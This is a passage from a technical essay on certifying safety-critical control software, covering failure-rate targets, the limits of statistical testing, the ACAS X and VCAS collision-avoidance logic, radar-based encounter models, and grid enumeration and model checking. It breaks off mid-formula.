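# Certifying the reliability of control systems by simulation and proof, and whether it works for neural controllers

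## Failure targets and why operating hours cannot demonstrate them

Before an airliner may carry passengers, its manufacturer must convince an aviation authority that the systems on board will fail rarely enough. Failures that would normally destroy the aircraft may occur only about once in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can demonstrate this rate by flying prototypes. Engineers instead multiply the measured failure rates of parts, run the control system against a computer model of its surroundings many millions of times, or prove mathematically that a design can never do certain things. Engineers developed these methods for conventional programs, in which a person wrote every rule. It is an open question how far the methods apply to a controller whose behaviour comes from a trained neural network.

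### The vocabulary, on one example

A collision-avoidance system on an airliner tracks nearby aircraft and, when one comes too close, instructs the pilots to climb or descend. The part that turns measurements into instructions is the *controller*. Its *input space* is the set of all signals it can receive. In a simple version, these are the distance to the other aircraft, the difference in height, and how fast each is changing. The *state space* is the set of all situations that the system and its surroundings can be in, which engineers describe by listing variables and their ranges. It is bigger than the input space because it also includes things the controller doesn't receive directly, such as the other aircraft's true position when the sensor reading is noisy, or a pilot's five-second delay in reacting.

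A *specification* is a statement precise enough to decide, for any state, whether the system's behaviour is correct. Studies of collision avoidance, for example, count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A computer can check any simulated flight for one, but "keep the aircraft apart" is too vague to check. The *operating distribution* is how often each situation occurs in real use. An airliner usually has no other aircraft near it, and very rarely meets one approaching head-on at the same height.

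The controller and the aircraft form a *closed loop*. An instruction to climb changes the aircraft's height, which changes the next measurement and therefore the next instruction. A *simulator* is a program that stands in for the aircraft, the traffic and the sensors, so that the whole loop can run on a computer. Replaying recorded inputs to the controller would miss any problems that its own instructions cause.

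### Severity classes and the one-in-a-billion figure

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the Federal Aviation Administration, gives the American guidance for large airliners. The agency grades *failure conditions*, which are effects on the aircraft and the people in it, regardless of which combination of broken parts caused them. The worse the effect, the rarer the condition has to be.

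| Class | Effect | Permitted frequency | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less (for reference only) |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
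| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

"Extremely improbable" means that nobody expects the condition to occur in the whole operational life of all aircraft of that type. Separately from the numerical target, designers have to assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however unlikely, and ensure that no such failure is catastrophic.

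The target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all catastrophic system failures together. Adding up every hazard to check that total proved onerous, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour. The figure therefore rests on a couple of round guesses. The FAA warns that meeting it is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

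A target of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour is still reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) estimate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, a system that just meets this target has about a one-in-ten chance of failing catastrophically at least once across the fleet. An airliner carries many such systems, so the chance that at least one of them fails is higher.

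### Hardware gets a number, software gets a process

For physical parts, engineers can derive a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour from quantities they can measure. In an example the FAA uses, a catastrophe takes two failures, one of which can go unnoticed for a while. If regular checks keep the chance that the hidden failure is already present to 1 in 1,000, and the other part fails about once in a million flight hours, multiplying the two gives 10⁻⁹ per hour without anyone having to test for a billion hours. The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent, so analysts search the design for common causes, such as a burst tyre that cuts two lines at once or a maintenance error that affects both parts.

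Software does not wear out. A fault in it is there from the first day and causes a failure when a particular combination of inputs occurs. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, argues that probabilities are unavoidable even though the program always fails on the same input, because nobody knows when that input will next arrive.

Engineers used to catch design errors by testing a system exhaustively, and the FAA accepts that this may still be enough for simple devices. For complex ones it is impossible, because nobody can determine all the states, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. Manufacturers instead rely on *development assurance*, which means controlling how people specify, write, review and test the software, with stricter control where a malfunction could be more severe. The usual standard for airborne software, DO-178C, has five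 levels, from A for software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure condition, through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor), to E for software with no effect on safety. Higher levels have more objectives, and someone other than the developer has to check more of them. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition inside a decision in the code can by itself change that decision's outcome.

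None of this yields a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini quote the reason given in a draft of the previous edition, DO-178B, which says that methods for estimating software error probabilities "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed to the level required". They interpreted this to mean that the authorities require a very low failure probability, cannot verify it, and settle for an insufficient method. Some readers called that a caricature. Others, as Littlewood and Strigini (2011) report with some dismay in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argued that if nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹, the standard was right not to require it.

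Leaving software without a reliability figure can also misdirect engineering effort. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) gives an example from the British defence laboratory Dstl. A system fails if part C fails (probability 10⁻⁵), or if the software and its mechanical backup (10⁻²) both fail. Analysts with no figure for the software commonly assume an implausibly small one, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes C look like the only part worth improving. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the software, the probability that it and its backup both fail is 10⁻⁴, ten times that of C failing, so they should be improved first.

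### Butler and Finelli's calculation

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, calculated whether testing finished software could show that it meets a failure target. A control program runs repeatedly, typically 10 to 100 times a second, and they assumed that each run has the same small probability p of failing. With K runs an hour, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), which is very nearly 1 − e^(−Ktp). This is the exponential distribution, which is determined by a single number, the mean time to failure.

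A target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a 10-hour mission corresponds to a mean time to failure of 10 / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹), or about 10¹⁰ hours. If n copies are tested until r failures occur, the expected test time is r/n times that long. Waiting for a single failure would take an expected 1.14 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies, and budgets for such expensive systems rarely allow more than ten. Stopping at the first failure gives the shortest test, but it leaves a large chance of passing a bad system or rejecting a good one, so a statistically sound test would take even longer.

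Their target is 10⁻⁹ over ten hours, which is ten times stricter than the 10⁻⁹ per flight hour in the guidance. Even at 10⁻⁹ per hour, 10,000 copies would have to run for more than eleven years.

Programmers fix the bugs they find in testing, so a program should become more reliable as testing goes on. *Reliability-growth models* fit a curve to the failure record as bugs are removed, and extend the curve to predict how reliable the repaired program is. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth, roughly along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. At ten inputs a second, their target is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, which the program would reach after 23 fixes if the line continued. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure only about once in 10¹⁴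 inputs, so finding it would take some 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even on the generous assumption that the line stays straight where no one has data.

The pattern seems to be general. Faults that cause frequent failures are found early, and the remaining ones are hard to find and fixing them improves reliability little. Littlewood cites Adams's study of large IBM systems, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. For safety-critical software, Littlewood thinks a more serious objection is that the last fix may have introduced a new fault, and the earlier record gives no limit on how bad that fault could be. A cautious assessor would treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free time since the repair, but this discards the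 data that made the growth model attractive.

The other hope was redundancy, which works well for hardware. Three teams write the same program separately and a voter compares the outputs, so the system fails only when at least two versions are wrong on the same input. If each version fails with probability p = 10⁻⁶ per run, and they fail independently, the chance of a double failure is about 3p², or 3 × 10⁻¹². At one run a second, that is about 10⁻⁸ per hour, from versions that one could test in a month or two. Without independence, the system could fail at any rate from zero to about 1 in 100 per hour.

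Knight and Leveson had already tested the assumption of independence, with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. Failures coincided far more often than independence predicts, and they rejected the assumption at the 99% confidence level. One cause is that separate teams make similar mistakes. Littlewood adds that some inputs are harder than others, so one version's failure is evidence that the input is hard and that the next version is more likely to fail on it too. Experiments agree that writing several versions helps. But finding out how much it helps in a given system requires measuring the rate of coincident failures, which has to be as low as the target itself. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours, with a true coincident rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. A hundred years of testing would most likely show no coincident failures. A tester who took this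 as proof of independence would calculate a coincident rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is too low by a factor of more than 300.

### What a clean record is worth

So far the tester has been waiting for failures. Suppose a system has instead run for t₀ hours without any. Littlewood and Strigini worked out what this says about the future with Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let λ be the unknown failure rate, and start with a flat prior, which favours no value of λ over any other. After t₀ clean hours the probability density of λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). The chance of surviving another t hours at a given rate is e^(−λt), and averaging it over that density gives

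P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has an even chance of surviving the next thousand, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving the next million. To have an even chance of surviving another billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without failure.

They concede that the flat prior is unrealistic, since no engineer starts from ignorance, so they reworked the problem for an observer who has some confidence in how the software was developed. The requirement is now a 50% chance of surviving 10⁶ hours, and the test is 10³ hours without failure. In one of their examples, the observer started with a probability of 0.458 and the test raised it to 0.5, so nearly all of the confidence was there before the test.

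The natural justification for such a prior is a development method with a good record, which is roughly what DO-178C relies on. But if we knew nothing about a method beforehand and it has succeeded n times out of n, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten therefore leave a 1-in-12 chance that the next product falls short. The best reply is probably the safety record of civil aircraft, which, as Littlewood grants, has vindicated the claims that engineers made before those aircraft entered service. He also points out that engineers who are just as competent do get it wrong, citing the loss of the European rocket Ariane 5 on its maiden flight in 1996.

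### The exception for systems with few inputs

Butler and Finelli did leave a door open. If each test is an independent trial that takes time R, the expected time to the first failure is

D ≈ R × K × t / P,

where K is the number of inputs per unit of time and P the permitted failure probability for a mission of length t. With R at a tenth of a second and the same target as before, the formula gives the test times below. The product R × K is the fraction of real time that a test needs, so each entry is the original 10¹⁰ hours divided by a speed-up.

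| Inputs arrive | Speed-up over real time | Expected test time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per second | 10 | 114,000 years |
| 1 per minute | 600 | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 36,000 | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 864,000 | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | about 26 million | 16 days |

They did not think this would help flight control. A digital flight-control system takes in ten or more inputs a second, and the tester cannot change that rate. Slower systems tend to do more work on each input, so R grows as K shrinks and the gain disappears. Checking whether each output is correct also often takes longer than producing it. They wrote that systems without these problems are usually not real-time systems, and did not consider them further.

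Cheap computing has weakened part of that argument. By 2011 Littlewood and Strigini thought very long simulated tests were feasible, and their doubts were now about the test equipment and the *oracle*, the program that checks each output against the specification. Ashmore reports that a control algorithm already in service can run around a million test cases a second on each processor core without the oracle, and 320 with it. Butler and Finelli's hardest example, at ten inputs a second, needs 3.6 × 10¹⁴ inputs for one expected failure. A thousand cores would run that many in about four days without the oracle and about 36 years with it, so checking the outputs takes nearly all of the computing time.

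The four-day figure, however, depends on treating every input as an independent trial. In flight control, the response to one reading can depend on many earlier ones, so Ashmore measures the testing of real-time software in hours. He calculates that a claim of 10⁻⁶ failures per hour would require 4.61 million hours of testing, which he thinks stretches plausibility.

Collision avoidance is easier to test than flight control. The controller takes in measurements continuously but rarely has to act, so engineers can state the requirement as a probability of failure per demand, as they do for the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear reactor. Here a demand is an encounter with another aircraft. Suppose, for simple arithmetic, that a dangerous encounter happens once in 100,000 flight hours. A target of 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour then permits one failure in 10,000 encounters. If a computer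 simulates each encounter in one second, a system that fails at exactly that rate should produce its first failure after an average of 10,000 seconds, which is less than three hours. The test is this short because it skips the 100,000 hours between encounters, which isn't possible for a flight-control computer because it has to act throughout the flight.

Each trial in this calculation is a complete closed-loop encounter that starts afresh, so false alarms in empty sky and errors that build up in memory over a long flight need separate tests. The three-hour figure also depends on the assumed traffic. If dangerous encounters actually happen once in 10,000 hours, the controller must fail in no more than one in 100,000 of them, and the test takes ten times as long. If the simulator leaves out a kind of encounter, more runs will not test it.

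## Specifying the states, inputs and operating conditions

Before anyone can simulate 10,000 encounters, someone has to decide what an encounter consists of: which variables describe it, what the controller should do in it, how often it happens, and how the aircraft move. A mistake at this stage carries through to every later calculation. A simulation can support a failure rate only if four conditions hold:

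1. The list of variables includes everything that affects the outcome, with a lower and an upper bound for each.
2. The specification settles, for every combination of values, whether the controller's behaviour is correct.
3. The operating distribution comes from recorded data.
4. The equations of motion have a known error, so that engineers can say how far a simulated aircraft may be from where a real one would be.

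Aircraft collision avoidance is a good problem to try them on, because engineers have been fitting statistical models to radar recordings of air traffic since the early 1980s.

### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

Large airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS II, which follows hand-written rules. According to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012), TCAS II extends both aircraft's flight paths in straight lines. If the aircraft will soon pass too close, it calculates a climb and a descent, assuming the pilot reacts after exactly five seconds, and picks the one that gives more separation. Over the decades, programmers added many exceptions to these rules.

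Its successor, ACAS X, uses a table of numbers computed in advance. The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, instructs pilots to climb or descend, and ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, can also advise turns. To produce the table, designers write the problem as a *Markov decision process*. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability T(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′ one step later, and a reward R(s, a), which is negative for anything the designers want to avoid. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action.

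*On the Validation of a UAV Collision Avoidance System* (Zou, Alexander and McDermid, 2016) gives a small example with two drones on a grid. At each step the intruder moves one square closer. It keeps its height with probability 0.5, moves one square up or down with probability 0.15 each, and moves two squares up or down with probability 0.1 each. The other drone can climb, descend or stay level. A command to climb moves it up one square with probability 0.7, has no effect with probability 0.2, and moves it down with probability 0.1. The penalty is 10,000 for a collision and 100 for a climb or descent, and the reward for staying level is 50.

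Suppose the drones are at the same height and one step from meeting. If our drone climbs, the chance of a collision is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.22, so the expected cost is 2,200 + 100 = 2,300. If the command to stay level also works 70% of the time, and otherwise moves the drone one square up or down with equal probability, the chance of a collision is 0.395 and the expected cost is higher, at 3,950 − 50 = 3,900. If the intruder is instead three squares higher, staying level leaves a 1.5% chance of a collision and has an expected cost of 150 − 50 = 100. Descending lowers the chance to 1% but raises the expected cost to 100 + 100 = 200. Staying level is now the better choice, even though it is riskier, because the designers also penalise unnecessary manoeuvres.

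Once the computer has the best action for every position one step from the meeting point, it can use those costs to find the best action two steps away, and so on backwards. This is *dynamic programming*. In general form, the computer repeatedly updates the value Q of taking action a in state s:

Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′).

The sum is over all possible next states s′, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count slightly less. The collision-avoidance model may need as many as 10 million states, and Kochenderfer and colleagues say it has more possible flight paths than there are particles in the universe. The calculation still took only ten minutes on a desktop computer, because it goes through the states without listing the paths. The resulting table took up about 300 megabytes.

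In flight, ACAS X estimates the current state once a second. Because the sensors are noisy, the estimate is a probability distribution over several states. The system looks up the action values for those states and issues the advisory that scores best.

### VCAS and its grid

Parts of ACAS X were still unpublished when Julian and Kochenderfer released VerticalCAS (VCAS), an open-source system inspired by an early version of ACAS Xa, in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). They aimed to compress the VCAS table into neural networks, but the table is itself a complete controller and is small enough to examine in full.

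| Variable | Range | Grid values |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the intruder relative to our aircraft | −8,000 to 8,000 ft | 65 |
| Our vertical rate | −6,000 to 6,000 ft/min | 39 |
| The intruder's vertical rate | −6,000 to 6,000 ft/min | 39 |
| Time until horizontal separation is lost (τ) | 0 to 40 s | 41 |
| Previous advisory | Nine advisories | 9 |

There are 65 × 39 × 39 × 41 = 4,053,465 states for each of the nine possible previous advisories, or about 36 million in all. The advisories are "clear of conflict", "do not climb", "do not descend", a climb and a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute, and four stronger versions of the climb and descent advisories, up to 2,500 feet per minute.

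The countdown τ replaces the whole horizontal geometry. When it reaches zero, the aircraft are too close horizontally, and only a height difference of at least 100 feet prevents a near mid-air collision. The state includes the previous advisory to satisfy the Markov property. Reversing an instruction from "climb" to "descend" incurs a penalty, and without this variable the current state would not be enough to determine whether an advisory is a reversal.

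In the simulated dynamics, each aircraft holds a constant acceleration for one second. If h is the intruder's relative height, v a vertical speed in feet per second and A an acceleration, then

new h = h + v(intruder) + ½A(intruder) − v(own) − ½A(own).

A pilot who receives the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute accelerates upwards at between 8.33 and 16.2 feet per second squared until the aircraft reaches that rate. The intruder can accelerate by up to an eighth of g in either direction. Each aircraft has three possible accelerations, the middle of its range with probability 0.5 and the two extremes with probability 0.25 each, so every action leads to at most nine next states.

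One error in these dynamics comes from the grid. An aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet per minute rises 25 feet in a second, but the 65 heights are on average 250 feet apart. Rounding to the nearest grid height would often put the aircraft back where it started, so the solver has to interpolate between neighbouring states. Zou and colleagues list this interpolation as a possible source of inaccuracy. The other error is that real aircraft don't accelerate exactly as the equation assumes. An acceleration that is wrong by one foot per second squared for ten seconds puts the aircraft 50 feet from its predicted height, half the vertical limit for a near mid-air collision. Engineers need to know the maximum height error to choose a safety margin. If the error never exceeds 50 feet, they can allow for it by counting every vertical miss of less than 150 feet as a failure.

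### What counts as correct

One way to define correct behaviour for VCAS is to require the controller to give the same advisory as the table in every state on the grid, as *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) does. This is easy to check, but the table is optimal only for the model that produced it, as Zou and colleagues point out. If the designers chose a wrong probability or cost for that model, a controller can match the table and still lead the aircraft into a collision.

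The alternative is to specify the outcome, that no near mid-air collision occurs. No controller can satisfy this in every state. Suppose both aircraft are level at the same height with three seconds left. Even at the strongest acceleration in the model, our aircraft climbs at most 73 feet in that time, less than the 100 feet it needs. The specification therefore has to exclude such states or compare the number of near mid-air collisions with and without the system.

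The specification also has to cover unnecessary alerts, since a system that alerts constantly would be useless to pilots. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that in some situations more than 80% of TCAS alerts occur during normal procedures with no risk of collision. In ACAS X, the penalties in the reward function set the balance between preventing collisions and avoiding unnecessary alerts, so they are part of the specification and someone has to justify them.

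### The operational design domain

The ranges in the VCAS table limit the controller's inputs but don't cover which airspace the aircraft is in or what equipment the other aircraft carries. Regulators use the term *operational design domain* (ODD) for the full set of conditions under which a system may operate. Christensen and colleagues place VCAS in European Class C airspace, where both aircraft broadcast their position but do not coordinate their manoeuvres.

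They note that some earlier authors wrote the ODD as ranges of the controller's inputs, while others included weather, time of day and the pilot's reaction time. They treat the two as equivalent for their purposes and adopt the ranges. This is reasonable for checking a controller against a table but not for estimating a collision rate, because a correct advisory can still end in a collision if the pilot reacts slowly, and the inputs don't include reaction time.

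The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants evidence that tests of a learned system cover its whole operational design domain (ODD) without gaps. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing each variable's range into bins and requiring at least one test in every combination of bins. Engineers can first remove combinations that physics makes irrelevant. For example, when two aircraft are only seconds from crossing paths, a large height difference cannot turn into a conflict. They can also remove combinations that are merely rare in the recorded data, but only with the regulator's consent. In the paper's case study on VCAS, an aircraft collision avoidance system, the removals cut the number of combinations by about 60%.

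For their study, Stefani and colleagues limited the relative height to 1,500 feet above or below and the vertical rates to 3,200 feet per minute, but allowed τ up to 60 seconds. Julian and Kochenderfer's grid stops at 40 seconds. If an engineer combined this operational design domain (ODD) with the original table, the approved range of τ would include 20 seconds for which the table has no entries. Stefani and colleagues say that their ranges are only meant to demonstrate the method, but the mismatch shows why the ODD's bounds need to be compared with the controller's.

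Covering every bin doesn't give a failure rate, because a test in a bin shows only that the controller was right at one point in it. Coverage also gives a bin that aircraft enter every day the same weight as one they enter once in ten years. Engineers need to know how often each situation occurs to estimate a failure rate.

### Turning radar tracks into encounters

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory builds *encounter models* to supply those frequencies. *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) describes one based on data from more than 120 American radars and about 24 million flight hours. A first filter found 5.2 million pairs of aircraft that might have come close. Applying stricter tests and removing formation flights, approaches to parallel runways, and encounters in military and other special airspace left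 411,867 encounters.

They described each encounter by sixteen variables, including the altitude layer, the class of airspace, each aircraft's speed, turn rate and vertical rate, their angle of approach, and the horizontal and vertical distances by which they missed each other. They then divided each variable into a few bins. Counting how often each combination of bins occurs would give almost all zeros, because there are about 450 billion possible combinations, or roughly a million for every recorded encounter.

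A *Bayesian network* avoids this by letting each variable depend directly on only a few others, with each dependence drawn as an arrow. An arrow from altitude layer to airspace class means that the table of probabilities for airspace class has a separate row for each layer. Kochenderfer and colleagues allowed at most five arrows into any variable, used a program to try different arrangements, and kept the one that scored best on the radar data.

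To generate a new encounter, a computer goes through the network in the order of the arrows. It first draws an altitude layer. Suppose it draws the lowest, which contains 197,960 of the recorded encounters, 22,504 of them in Class B airspace (the zones around the busiest airports). The computer adds one to the count for each of the four airspace classes so that no probability is exactly zero. The probability of Class B is therefore 22,505 / 197,964, or about 0.114. Once all sixteen variables have a bin, the computer picks an exact value within each bin at random.

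A second network updates the turn rates and vertical rates every second, from 40 seconds before the closest approach to 10 seconds after it. The simulator places the two aircraft so that they would miss each other by the chosen distance if nobody intervened. It then runs the same encounter with and without the collision-avoidance system. Engineers multiply the share of encounters that end in a near mid-air collision by the number of encounters per flight hour to get an hourly rate.

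The baseline without the system is imperfect because some of the recorded pilots were probably obeying TCAS at the time, and the radar data don't show which. Kochenderfer and colleagues expected little bias from this because American pilots responded to TCAS fairly rarely.

This model is for *correlated* encounters, in which both aircraft carry a transponder (a radio that answers radar with the aircraft's identity and height) and at least one is in contact with air traffic control. The controller has usually warned at least one pilot already, so the two aircraft's movements are related and the model has to sample their flight paths together. In an *uncorrelated* encounter, no controller is involved and the aircraft meet by chance, so the model can sample each path separately. Weinert, Harkleroad and colleagues (2013) built the second version of such a model, the *Uncorrelated Encounter Model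 of the National Airspace System*, using data from 229 radars over four separate weeks in 2010.

Many aircraft in uncorrelated encounters have no transponder, and most radars cannot measure their height. Weinert and colleagues used light aircraft with transponders as stand-ins. An earlier comparison supported this substitution for ordinary powered aircraft, but balloons and gliders fly too differently and have a separate model. There was no model for two airliners meeting over the open ocean, because no available data covered such encounters in enough detail.

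### How a specification fails

In 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS had told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the crew told to climb followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, reversing the other aircraft's advisory would have prevented the accident, but TCAS did not recognise that one crew was not complying. Pilot compliance was a *missing variable*, and it is also missing from VCAS, where pilots always comply. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that logic optimised for a pilot who always responds in the same way can become less safe when real pilots deviate.

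Engineers can look for missing variables by grouping recorded flights in the same state and comparing what happened next. If the outcomes vary more than the model's probabilities allow, or if something earlier in the flight helps to predict them, the list of variables is incomplete. Poor performance on one type of encounter can also be a sign that the model is missing a situation. In tests on the same encounters, an early version of ACAS X issued 40% fewer alerts than TCAS overall, but 38% more on approaches to parallel runways. The designers had not included such approaches in the model they used to optimise the table.

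A *false assumption of independence* is harder to see, because the histogram of each variable can match the recorded data even when the assumption is wrong. If a program draws turn rates and climb rates separately, it will produce some aircraft that climb steeply while turning sharply, which few real aircraft do. VCAS has a similar problem over time, since it draws the intruder's acceleration afresh every second. The probability that the intruder accelerates downwards as hard as the model allows for five seconds in a row is 0.25⁵, or about 1 in 1,000. But a pilot might begin a descent of 1,200 feet per minute this way, so it probably happens much more often. Comparing pairs of variables, and successive seconds, in the simulated and recorded encounters can reveal such errors.

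*Thin data* affect the rare situations that matter most. Only 5,719 of the encounters in the 2008 model, or 1.4%, were above 29,000 feet, where airliners cruise. Adding one to every count also gives a probability to combinations that the radars never recorded. Between 18,000 and 29,000 feet, the radars recorded 7,718 encounters and none in Class B, C or D airspace, which does not exist at that height, yet the rule would place about one simulated encounter in 2,600 there. That error is probably harmless, but the same rule sets the probability of every other unrecorded combination. By contrast, the model never generates a vertical rate above 5,000 feet per minute, so no random encounter drawn from it starts with either aircraft in the part of the VCAS grid between 5,000 and 6,000.

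The data for the 2008 model were judged sufficient once adding more encounters changed no probability by more than 0.0001. This test works for common events, but a probability of 0.00001 could rise almost tenfold without exceeding that limit. A more useful check is to trace the simulated near mid-air collisions back to the table entries that produced them. If most of them come from entries with only a few recorded encounters, the estimated collision rate depends on those few encounters.

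Finally, *traffic changes*. The 2008 data run from December 2007 to August 2008, so they include no autumn and almost no unmanned aircraft. Kochenderfer and colleagues warned in that report against using the model for unmanned aircraft without adjustment, unless controllers and operators treat them exactly like manned aircraft. Zou and colleagues raised the same problem for ACAS Xu, which its designers had tested on encounters between manned aircraft. To detect a change, engineers can put recent radar data through the same filters and see whether encounters now fall into bins that used to be almost empty. They can also compare the number of alerts per flight hour in service with the number the simulation predicted. Data for this exist at least in the United States, where an FAA programme had recorded more than 100,000 encounters with TCAS alerts by 2012.

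## Checking every state: enumeration, model checking and proof

Once engineers have listed a system's variables and their ranges, they can check every state instead of a sample if the state space is small enough or the equations of motion are simple enough. There are three main ways to do this.

| Method | What it takes in | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | The controller, a finite grid of states, and a specification that can judge each one | The controller is correct at every grid point |
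| Probabilistic model checking | A finite model with a probability for every transition | The exact probability of failure in that model, from every starting state |
| Hybrid-system proof | Equations of motion, with limits on what the pilots and aircraft may do | No failure from any state in a stated region, including states between grid points, as long as the limits hold |

Only model checking gives a probability of failure, because enumeration and proof take no account of how often each state occurs.

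### Going through the grid

At Ashmore's speed of a million test cases a second without an oracle, a single processor core gets through the 36.5 million states of the VCAS grid in 36 seconds. Using an oracle reduces the speed to 320 test cases a second, so the same grid takes 32 hours. Julian and Kochenderfer computed the table itself in only a few minutes.

Checking every state becomes harder as we add variables. If we include the pilot's reaction time and our aircraft's horizontal speed, with 40 values each, we multiply the number of states by 1,600. Two more such variables multiply it by 1,600 again.

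| Grid | States | One core, no oracle | One core, with oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 36.5 million | 36 seconds | 32 hours |
| Two more variables | 58 billion | 16 hours | 5.8 years |
| Four more variables | 93 trillion | 3 years | 9,200 years |

A thousand cores would cut the 5.8 years to about two days, but the 9,200 years only to about nine years. The real system is already near or beyond the middle row. Christensen and colleagues put the full state spaces of ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu at up to 10,000 times the size of the simplified tables they studied.

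Each check so far concerns a single decision, but whether the closed loop fails depends on a series of decisions. The computer can check these series by working backwards, as it does when it calculates the table. It marks every state at τ = 0 in which the aircraft are less than 100 feet apart in height. Then it marks every state at τ = 1 from which the controller's advisory can lead to a marked state, and so on up to τ = 40. Each state has up to nine next states, so this takes about 330 million look-ups, or five and a half minutes at a million a second.

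### Between the grid points

A next state seldom falls exactly on the grid, and neither does a real aircraft. ACAS X deals with this by interpolation. It averages the scores at the surrounding grid points, giving more weight to closer ones, and picks the advisory with the best average. This can produce an advisory that none of the surrounding points has. Suppose the scores, on an invented scale where higher is better, are these:

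| Intruder's relative height | Climb | Descend | No advisory | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ft below (grid point) | 10 | 0 | 6 | Climb |
| 100 ft above (grid point) | 0 | 10 | 6 | Descend |
| Same height (interpolated) | 5 | 5 | 6 | No advisory |

An engineer who checks only the grid points finds two sensible advisories but misses the state in which the aircraft are heading straight for each other and the pilot gets no warning.

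VCAS uses the entry for the nearest grid point instead. The engineer has therefore checked every advisory it gives, but for a state that may be 125 feet higher or lower, half the average spacing between grid points.

One remedy is to bound how fast the outcome can change between grid points. Let m be the vertical distance at which the aircraft pass each other. If m changes by at most L for each unit of some variable, and grid points are d apart, every state is within d/2 of a grid point, so its m is at most L × d/2 smaller than the value there. In VCAS, changing the starting height by one foot changes m by at most one foot, and changing either aircraft's vertical rate by one foot per second changes m by at most 40 feet over 40 seconds. If the grid were evenly spaced, the steps would be 250 feet and 5.3 feet per second, and m at any state would be at most 125 + 105 + 105 = 335 feet smaller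 than at the nearest grid point. If the aircraft missed each other by at least 435 feet starting from every grid point, they would therefore miss by at least 100 feet starting from any state in between.

That is a demanding requirement for a system designed to limit how often it alerts. Halving all three spacings halves the allowance but requires eight times as many states. The more serious problem is that the bound holds only where neighbouring states lead to the same advisories. Where the advisory changes from climb to descend, the outcome can jump, and no value of L is large enough.

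The other remedy is to check a whole cell of the grid at once, by calculating with ranges instead of single values. Suppose the intruder is level, 300 to 350 feet above us, and we are climbing at 25 to 30 feet per second with five seconds left. If neither aircraft accelerates, ours gains 125 to 150 feet, so the aircraft end up between 150 and 225 feet apart. Every state in the cell is safe, including the infinitely many that nobody tried. If the intruder starts 200 to 250 feet above us, the same calculation gives a separation of 50 to 125 feet. The cell fails the check although some states in it are safe, so the computer splits it and checks each half.

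Christensen and colleagues compare both kinds of check. They checked every grid point of VCAS, so their result holds at those points. An earlier study of ACAS Xu's horizontal logic divided the state space into 304,000 boxes and used neural network verification tools to check each box as a whole. Its result holds throughout each box but covers only τ = 0 and one fixed speed for each aircraft.

### An exact failure probability

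Working backwards through the grid shows which states can lead to a failure. With a small change it also shows how likely the failure is. *Probabilistic model checking* does this for a *Markov chain*, which is what remains of a Markov decision process once a controller has settled the action in every state. Let pₜ(s) be the probability of a failure within t steps of state s. It is always 1 if s is itself a failure. For any other state, p₀(s) is 0, and

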